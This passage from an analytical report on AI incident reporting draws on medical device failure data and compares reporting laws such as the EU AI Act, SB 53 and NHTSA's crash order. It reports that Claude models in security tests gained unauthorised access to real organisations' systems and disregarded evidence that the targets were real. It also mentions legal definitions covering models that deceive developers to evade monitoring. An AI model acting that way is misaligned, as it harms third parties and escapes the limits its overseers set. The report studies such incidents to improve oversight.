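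The investigation also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted LINQ heart monitors, which use AI to filter their alerts, had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. As with pacemakers, the manufacturer decided whether its own device had failed. Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that the device had missed something in only one case. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed.

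### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). Manufacturers blamed diagnostic or measurement errors for 109 of the 182 recall events. The study estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall within one year of clearance, 93.5% within three years and 91.8% within five. That is a risk of about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two, and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, which is consistent with patients and doctors finding problems that a trial could have caught.

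Ren and colleagues found that a lower share of devices had been recalled, 43 of 903 (4.8%). Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were only software. The higher figure is more relevant to AI controllers because they need equipment to act on, although the equipment itself probably explains much of the difference. Only six of the devices were implants. Two of those had been recalled, but with so few implants, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

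All of these percentages are shares of products, not of copies in use, so they can't be compared with malfunctions per device-year.

### The rule of three

Since the existing evidence is so indirect, operators of an AI controller will have to measure its failure rate themselves. They may well see no failures at first. The rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit for it.

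Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, whatever happens in the other trials. The chance of no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *pN* is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*N*.

Treating a device-year as one trial, it takes about 3,000 failure-free device-years to show that the rate is below 1 per 1,000. The table applies the same calculation to some of the rates for pacemakers and ICDs:

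| Rate to beat | Failures per 1,000 device-years | Failure-free device-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| ICDs in the old registries | 25.9 | 116 |
| The better recent ICDs | 0.5 | 6,000 |
| Confirmed software malfunctions | 0.035 | 86,000 |

If one failure occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, so showing a rate below 1 per 1,000 takes 4,700 device-years instead of 3,000.

These numbers hold only if someone notices and records every failure. In the favourable example for ICDs, only 37% of software failures could be found in the records. If the same were true of an AI controller, 3,000 device-years without a recorded failure would show only that the rate was below about 2.7 per 1,000.

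Updates also make the task harder, because failure-free use of an old version is weak evidence about a new one. An operator with 1,000 copies and monthly updates collects only 83 device-years per version, so even with no failures the upper limit on the failure rate is 36 per 1,000 device-years. The operator would need 36,000 copies to get that limit below 1 per 1,000 before the next update. These figures assume the most pessimistic case, in which evidence from earlier versions doesn't count at all. A small update may leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged, but someone would have to show that it did.

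The comparison also depends on whether failures are counted per year or per decision. At 70 beats a minute, a pacemaker monitors about 37 million heartbeats a year, so one failure per 1,000 device-years is one per 37 billion heartbeats. For an AI controller that makes one decision an hour, the same yearly rate is one failure per 8.8 million decisions, about 4,200 times the pacemaker's rate per heartbeat.

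### Why a shared fault breaks the rule

An operator could reach 3,000 device-years by running 3,000 copies of the same model for one year, or 36,000 copies for a month. But the rule of three would not apply to those device-years, because it requires independent trials and copies of one model share every fault.

Suppose the model fails in a situation that arises about once in ten years and affects all the copies at once, such as a new epidemic. A one-year trial has a 90% chance of missing it, whether there are 3,000 copies or 3 million. By the rule of three again, but with years as the trials, the operator would have to wait 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

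Most failures fall between completely independent and completely shared. A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that would give as much evidence as *N* related ones: *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between failures in any two copies. The table applies it, with illustrative correlations, to 3,000 copies that ran for a year without a failure.

| Correlation between copies | Equivalent independent device-years | Upper limit per 1,000 device-years |
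|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 750 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 950 |

A correlation of just 0.01 makes the upper limit 30 times as high, and the operator can't estimate the correlation from a year without failures.

Pacemakers also share faults, but they usually don't all fail together. The Aurora defibrillator's fault delayed shocks for one patient at a time, so Medtronic could correct the software while thousands of other devices kept working. But one disabled step in Philips' monitoring software affected every customer at once. An AI controller is more like the Philips software if it runs on a central server or if all its copies receive an update on the same night.

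### Which figures can serve as a starting estimate?

A starting estimate is a first guess to use until the AI controller has a record of its own. The device figures vary in how well they suit that purpose:

| Device figure | Use it for an AI controller? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded ICD shocks: 5 to 12 per 100 person-years | Yes, as a rough guide to wrong actions in a narrow task | It counts wrong actions whatever their cause |
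| Software failures missing from the records: at least 63% in the ICD example | Yes, as a rough minimum | A wrong decision often leaves no broken part to examine |
| Failed firmware installations: 0.003% to 0.161%, depending on the problem | Only for installing software on similar equipment | It does not cover how a new model behaves |
| Confirmed software malfunctions: about 3.5 per 100,000 device-years | Only as a minimum for the code around the model | It leaves out wrong decisions and faults fixed without surgery |
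| Failures that need only one or two conditions: 97% | No | A model's inputs don't divide into a short list of conditions |
| Software's share of recalls | No | It depends on how often the hardware fails |
| Recalls of AI medical devices: 5% to 6% of products | No | It counts products, and most of them only produce images or advice |

Suppose a hospital lets an AI controller run 500 infusion pumps for a year. It would expect 0.02 failures based on the rate of confirmed software malfunctions, or about 26 wrong actions based on the lower estimate for unneeded ICD shocks. The hospital should plan for about 26, and perhaps more, because engineers have been refining ICDs for decades. If it checked every action for a year and found no wrong ones, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 6 per 1,000 pump-years. This is far below the 51 per 1,000 for ICD shocks, so the hospital could stop using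 the ICD figure. It would still know very little about faults that all 500 pumps share but that nothing has yet triggered.

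## What must be reported today when an AI system fails?

If an AI controller made one of those 500 infusion pumps give a patient a dangerous dose, US device rules would require the manufacturer to tell the FDA, as they would for any other pump. Most AI controllers are not medical devices, though. For them, the duty to report depends on where the system runs, what it controls and sometimes how much computing power its developer used to train it.

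The table compares the FDA's rules with four newer ones: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) order on automated vehicle crashes. As of December 2026, the AI Act's main reporting duty and the New York law have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who can read the report | Exposure required? |
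|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules (in force) | Manufacturers; hospitals have narrower duties | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days; 5 working days in urgent cases | The public | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities and the European Commission | No |
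| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest AI models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, who may pass it to other authorities | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", defined much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials | No |
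| NHTSA order (since 2021, current version since June 2025) | 106 named companies | Crashes in which the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days if severe; otherwise the 15th of the next month | The public, with some details removed | No |

None of the five rules requires a company reporting an individual failure to state how much its product has been used, so no one can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone.

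### The EU's postponed duty

The EU's main rule is in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of that part of the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system is involved in a serious incident, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the definition, which covers four kinds of harm:

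- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report harm that the system caused directly or indirectly, as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, in some cases, when the organisation using the system does. If the investigation will take longer, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

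Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Such a rule is less necessary in device reporting because a laboratory can keep a returned pacemaker for years, whereas an update to an AI model can replace every copy of the failed version overnight.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical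 infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Under Article 73, providers of medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device regulations already cover deaths and injuries. If an AI-controlled insulin pump killed a patient, the report would come under the device regulations. If a diagnostic device illegally discriminated against one group of patients, the provider would report that under Article 73. This avoids reporting the same death twice, but anyone counting all the deaths involving AI in Europe will have to combine at least two sets of records.

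AI in machinery, including many equipment controllers, is also moving to separate rules. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, the Commission must add requirements based on Article 73 to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments also narrow what counts as a "safety component", which is one of the ways AI in a product becomes high-risk. A component that its provider intends only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count as having a safety function. A factory controller sold to save energy might therefore not be covered by the reporting duty, even though it could injure someone.

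Providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, because that chapter of the Act took effect in August 2025. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, leaves this duty to other documents.

### California and New York

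SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

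- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

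A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Ordinary failures of AI controllers fall well below SB 53's reporting threshold. If a trained model set an infusion pump to ten times the intended dose and the patient died, SB 53 would apply only if the model was large enough and the error counted as "loss of control", a term the law doesn't define. Even then, the hospital would have no duty under SB 53, and the pump's manufacturer would have one only if it had trained a frontier model itself.

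A report has to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to name the model version, say how many copies were running, or explain the cause.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the confidential portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Cal OES must also write an anonymised yearly summary, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. If that summary contains very few incidents,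 it will be hard to tell whether frontier models rarely fail, their failures rarely meet the definition, or developers didn't notice them.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. California allows 15 days. New York's reports will contain the same four items as California's, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and will also be confidential. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that the new state office can require follow-up reports, so New York could ask for more detail without passing another law.

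### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is the closest thing in the United States to a working reporting system for AI controllers. It distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system is meant to do all of the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls steering and speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over.

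For both kinds, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies also have five days to report a crash after which a vehicle has to be towed, and they must report many minor crashes monthly.

The order avoids some of the weaknesses of device reporting. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not anyone suspects the software. The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. NHTSA also gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier where it can match them, so readers can avoid counting the crash twice.

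But a company can report a crash only if it learns of it. Automated driving systems usually record detailed data and send them to the company. Many privately owned cars with driver assistance record much less, and their manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A manufacturer whose cars send more data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars send little.

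Counts of reported crashes can make automated driving systems look far more dangerous than driver assistance, partly because the reporting rules differ. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 reports involving driver assistance, even though driver assistance is in millions of cars and automated driving systems are in far fewer. About 2,615 of the 5,425 are minor crashes that companies would not have to report for driver assistance. Better data recording and heavier use of each vehicle probably explain some of the rest of the gap. Without the distance driven, nobody can tell how much difference in safety remains.

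Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles have travelled. Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's vehicles drove 20 million miles and B's drove 2 million, A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 5, so A had the lower crash rate despite reporting more crashes.

When NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026, some people asked it to collect more data. It declined to add mileage because it regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable given the order's original purpose, but NHTSA's argument about the burden on companies is less convincing. It estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report on automated driving spent two hours a month on a mileage figure (a guess, based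 on NHTSA's estimate of two hours per crash report), that would add 1,608 hours, or 8%. The added burden could be much higher for driver assistance, because many cars may not record how far they travel with the system on.

NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses. In June 2025, it stopped requiring companies with no crashes to file a monthly report saying so. This saves paperwork, but a month without a report could now mean that a company had no crashes, had no vehicles on the road, or failed to report.

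### Voluntary databases and the news

Outside driving and medicine, most public records of AI failures are voluntary. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, most of them links to news stories. Editors decide whether a story describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database. Ten articles about one event should therefore count as one incident, whereas MAUDE counts ten reports of one event separately.

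The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents automatically by searching news coverage. It has also published a common reporting framework, a standard set of details to record about each incident so that different countries' records can be compared. The framework does not oblige anyone to report an incident. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 refers to both the monitor and the framework.

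These collections help identify what kinds of failure occur, but counts based on news coverage can't give failure rates. Suppose AI systems fail 1,000 times in each of two years, and journalists report 2% of the failures in the first year and 6% in the second because the subject has become popular. The count would rise from 20 to 60 although the number of failures stayed the same. If people also used the systems twice as much in the second year, the failure rate would have halved.

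Journalists also prefer dramatic failures by famous companies. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will get more coverage than a controller that ruins a batch of chemicals at a small factory. Correcting for this would require knowing how many failures of each kind went unreported, and we can't learn that from the news. Failures that nobody outside the company has noticed won't be counted at all until the company discloses them.

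### A test case from September 2026

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The incidents happened during security tests in which the models were supposed to attack fictional targets. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

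The search for these incidents began after another company's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of the four incidents happens |
| April | The earliest of the other three happens |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment and reached another company's systems |
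| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes the three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September | Anthropic publishes its assessment of all four |

Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents in a day and published them within a week. The earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. As with the Philips monitoring software, nearly all of the delay came before detection, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference.

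Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed a model could have obtained internet access. It found six runs in which a model had entered outside systems, or one in 23,500. The review missed a set of runs, so Anthropic discovered the seventh case, the January incident, only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar or greater severity, which makes the rate seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

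The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, and neither measures how likely a model is to do this when it has the opportunity. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no reason to attack anything, and many of the 141,006 runs may not have had a working connection. The rate among runs with a working connection would be 0.6% if there were 1,000 of them and 10% if there were only 60. Medtronic's weakened shocks raised the same problem, because the fault could show up only in defibrillators that had delivered a shock.

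When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. These figures are closer to the actual risk in that situation, but the situation was artificial, and Anthropic is unsure how well the results apply to the real world.

To calculate a useful rate, a reader would need to know:

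- how many runs combined a task of this kind with a working internet connection, for each model
- how long those runs lasted, because a run of 34 hours offers more opportunities than one of 10 (the seven runs ranged between roughly those lengths)
- how severe an event had to be before Anthropic counted it
- what share of such events the search would find

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result alone can't rule out that the search misses half of the incidents it should find.

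It is also unclear whether to count seven runs, four incidents or one fault. Four of the runs involved the same test and target, and one outside partner built all the test environments. The runs were therefore far from independent, so a standard confidence interval based on seven failures would be too narrow.

Anthropic's explanation of the cause also changed between the two publications. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by disregarding evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Anyone who had entered the cause in a database in July would have recorded only a configuration error. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, which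 is more than outsiders usually get when a pacemaker manufacturer examines a returned device.

The count of four also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. The case would belong in a count of incidents involving the model, though not in one limited to Anthropic's test environments.

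SB 53, the only one of the two state laws in force at the time, probably did not require the four incidents to be reported. Anthropic described intrusions into computer systems and loss of data, not deaths, injuries or anything near $1 billion of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. It is harder to tell whether the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies, because that could depend on whether the damage counts as serious harm to property.

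## What would AI incident reporting need in order to do better?

Each requirement in this table responds to a documented weakness in device reporting. The last column shows where people have already tried something similar.

| Requirement | Weakness in device reporting | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers state how much each version is used | MAUDE does not show how many devices are in use | Pacemaker makers' annual reports, which let Maisel's team calculate failure rates |
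| Each report identifies the exact model, settings and surrounding software | Some reports lack the device's identification code | Device codes, which the FDA has not validated |
| Developers keep logs for later examination | Fewer than a quarter of removed ICDs went back to the manufacturer | Automated driving systems, which usually record detailed data |
| Reports include malfunctions that hurt nobody | Hospitals do not have to report them | Aviation, and device manufacturers if a repeat could cause serious harm |
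| Dates show every delay | 15.5% of reports had a missing or invalid date | FDA reports with valid dates, which exposed 600,497 late ones |
| Everyone uses the same list of failure types | A software fault may appear only under "Over-Sensing" | The FDA's problem codes, with mixed results |
| Each incident has a link to its repair and to the repair's own failures | Faults that Abiomed fixed in 2019 appeared as a recall in 2026 | Recall records, which describe repairs but are separate from event reports |
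| People other than the developer can report | Manufacturers usually judge their own devices | Doctors, who exposed the Guidant short circuits |
| Somebody actively searches the usage data | Philips' missing alerts went unnoticed for up to two years | Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts |

Published proposals for AI incident reporting overlap with much of this list. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances.

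The OECD's framework has a similar scope. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, each of which appeared in at least three of the schemes or added an essential detail, and made seven mandatory. This method makes it easier for countries to agree, but it tends to repeat the existing schemes' omissions. None of the framework's eight groups of criteria specifically covers how much a system is used.

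### Usage figures and versions

Usually only the developer knows how many copies of a model are running and for how long. The developer should file these figures for each version every quarter, even if nothing has failed. Some failures also require a narrower count than hours of operation. Medtronic's weakened-shock fault, for example, could affect only patients who received a shock.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that reports include the model's size, the sources of its training data and whether anyone audited it before release. Those details could help explain a failure, but they can't turn a count of failures into a rate.

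Pacemaker manufacturers publish how many of each model they have sold, even though their competitors can see the figures. AI developers may still object that usage figures are trade secrets because they show how well a product sells. If a developer had a good reason for secrecy, the regulator could publish a range instead. A range of "500 to 1,000 sites" for a controller would give its failure rate to within a factor of two, whereas losses in reporting left the number of software failures in the ICD example uncertain by a factor of 44.

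The case for keeping technical details confidential is stronger. FAS, a US science policy organisation, has proposed a national reporting hub where only government agencies could see sensitive specifications. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that companies may report too little if they fear exposing intellectual property.

A model's name is not enough to identify the version that failed. Two Emblem defibrillators with the same model number could differ almost fiftyfold in failure rate, depending on the battery. AI models depend heavily on the software around them, which gives them instructions and tools. According to Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform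 a stronger one.

Developers could identify versions with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, but the code does not reveal what is in the file. A report should have separate hashes for the model, the settings and the surrounding software. With a single hash for everything, two hospitals that ran the same model with slightly different settings would have unrelated codes, and nobody would see that their failures might share a cause.

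### Logs, and the cost of keeping them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information an investigator needs: activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools the system could use. Existing public databases collect none of these. For an AI controller, the log should show what the model received, what it output and what the equipment then did. If an infusion pump gives ten times the intended dose, those records show whether the sensor, the model or the code between the model and the pump caused the error.

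The same paper describes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft would commit developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that keeps no logs could meet that commitment by reporting almost nothing, so a duty to keep logs has to be in place before an incident happens.

The amount of storage that logs need depends on what the system senses. A controller that records one kilobyte of numbers every second produces about 32 gigabytes a year, so a year of logs from 600 copies would fit on a large hard drive. A controller with a camera that records 5 megabits a second could produce 54 gigabytes a day. Its developer might reasonably keep the numbers for years and delete most of the video after a few weeks. This would lose some evidence, because incidents can take months to find. Anthropic took about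 seven months to find its January 2026 incident. Keeping a random sample of the video would help with common failures but not with rare ones.

Logs can also contain medical records or private conversations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests separate versions of a report for the public, for people trying to reproduce the failure, and for courts. The public version would avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports.

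Having several versions of a report makes sense, but dropping the narrative would lose too much information. Researchers investigated calcium on defibrillator leads by searching the written descriptions in MAUDE, and a new kind of failure will not yet have a category to search by. The regulator could receive the full narrative and publish it without identifying details. The developer could keep the logs, as long as it has a duty not to delete them.

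### Near misses without a flood of reports

The OECD framework covers incidents that caused harm and "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes near misses among its criteria for judging official reporting systems. Another criterion is whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024, which helps identify laws that are rarely put into practice.

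One objection is that AI systems make too many small mistakes for anyone to read all the reports. Suppose 600 copies of a controller each make one decision a minute, or about 315 million decisions a year. If one in 100,000 is slightly wrong, that one product will make about 3,150 mistakes a year.

Developers should file individual reports only for failures that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, the test that device manufacturers already use. They can count the rest by type and publish the totals each quarter. The FDA's exemption programme used a similar method but kept the totals out of MAUDE.

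Developers can count some near misses without anyone judging each case. If a controller has a fixed limiter that blocks dangerous commands, the developer can count how often the limiter acts. A sudden rise would be a warning even if nobody was hurt. This works only for dangers the limiter's designers anticipated.

The unsolved questions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) include what mandatory reporting should cover and how to support voluntary reporting of everything else. The paper also notes that collecting reports does not reduce risk unless somebody analyses them, so a regulator should not demand more individual reports than its staff can read.

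### Liability and the example of aviation

A company may be reluctant to report a near miss if an injured customer's lawyer could later use the report in court. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests offering companies liability protection, or credit with regulators for acting in good faith, if they disclose near misses.

A 2014 EU regulation on aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, and requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites this as proof that a duty to report can coexist with protection from punishment. The regulation does show that one law can contain both, but not how many more failures people report as a result.

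NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers in the United States since 1976, so that they don't have to report to the regulator that could penalise them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses whether AI incidents should be reported to a regulator or to an agency with no regulatory powers. NASA's reports have led to many safety warnings but, like MAUDE's, they can't show how often something goes wrong.

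The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a pilot who reports a mistake may worry about losing a licence, while an AI company is more likely to fear lawsuits and lost customers. Aviation's approach would probably work best for individual engineers and operators who notice failures.

The law could bar courts from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting injured people sue. US device rules provide part of this protection, since filing a report is not an admission that the device was to blame. Companies that hide failures should get no protection. Guidant was prosecuted for misleading the FDA, not for making a device that could short-circuit.

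### Dates and failure types

A report needs at least four dates: when the failure happened, when somebody noticed it, when the developer filed the report and when the public could read it. Anyone can then calculate each delay. The reporting form should reject impossible dates but let people enter a range if they don't know the exact day.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Deadlines would not have helped much in the Philips and Anthropic cases. Most of the delay there came before anyone noticed the failure, so the date of the failure matters as much as the date of the report.

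The existing AI databases show why a shared list of failure types is necessary. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database, which had 657 incidents in May 2024, with AIAAIC, another public collection, which had 905. The two recorded different details in different formats. Their totals can't be meaningfully added because the same event could be in both, and AIAAIC also covers controversies in which nobody was harmed.

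One label per failure is not enough, because faulty code can cause over-sensing and a weak battery can trigger a software response. It would be better to ask three separate questions:

- What did the system do wrong? For example, it acted when it should not have, acted too late or did nothing.
- What set off the failure?
- Where was the fault: in the input, the model, the surrounding software, the equipment or the way people used it?

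The developer has to be able to answer "unknown" to the last two, and should be able to change an answer later without deleting the old one. Anthropic, for example, changed its explanation of its 2026 incidents within two months.

### Following the repair

The published proposals differ most on what should happen after a report. The OECD framework, by design, gives no guidance on corrective action. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which focuses on national security, would use incident reports to improve AI providers' security and safety procedures.

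Neither approach is enough if nobody checks whether the repair worked. The first Accolade update had faults of its own, and retraining a model can also introduce new ones. Each repair should therefore have its own number, and reports of later failures it may have caused should include that number. Usage figures for the new version should also start from zero.

### Reports from outsiders

Most of the proposals would let people other than developers report incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes a combination of mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The OECD framework would let anyone submit a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that other industries usually allow, but do not require, the public to report.

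Outsiders often see failures first, but they rarely know which version of the software they were using. A "report a problem" button in the product could solve this by attaching the version hashes and a reference to the relevant logs. If the developer and a user report the same event, the two reports should share an event number but remain separate, because a disagreement between them may be informative.

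CSET also recommends that an independent agency investigate incidents whose details are unclear when first reported. The developer would then no longer be the only one assessing its own product.

A detailed public report could teach attackers how to make other copies of a system fail. Computer security specialists usually deal with this risk by delaying publication. OpenAI keeps reports of weaknesses in its own systems confidential while it works on a fix, and asks whoever found the weakness to do the same. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software, does not commit to a strict timetable for publication.

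AI incident reporting could allow similar delays in publishing details, but with a time limit, because some weaknesses in trained models may never be completely fixed. The regulator and affected customers should get the details immediately. The public should see that an incident happened and when the details will be published.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Active surveillance of an AI system requires access to the company's own records, which a few outsiders have recently begun to get. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like" access. The company compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, though examiners have legal powers and METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*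 named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably. EconoTimes describes METR's terms, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe Apollo's, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes Transluce's.

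| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
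| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is not taking payment from OpenAI.

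Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

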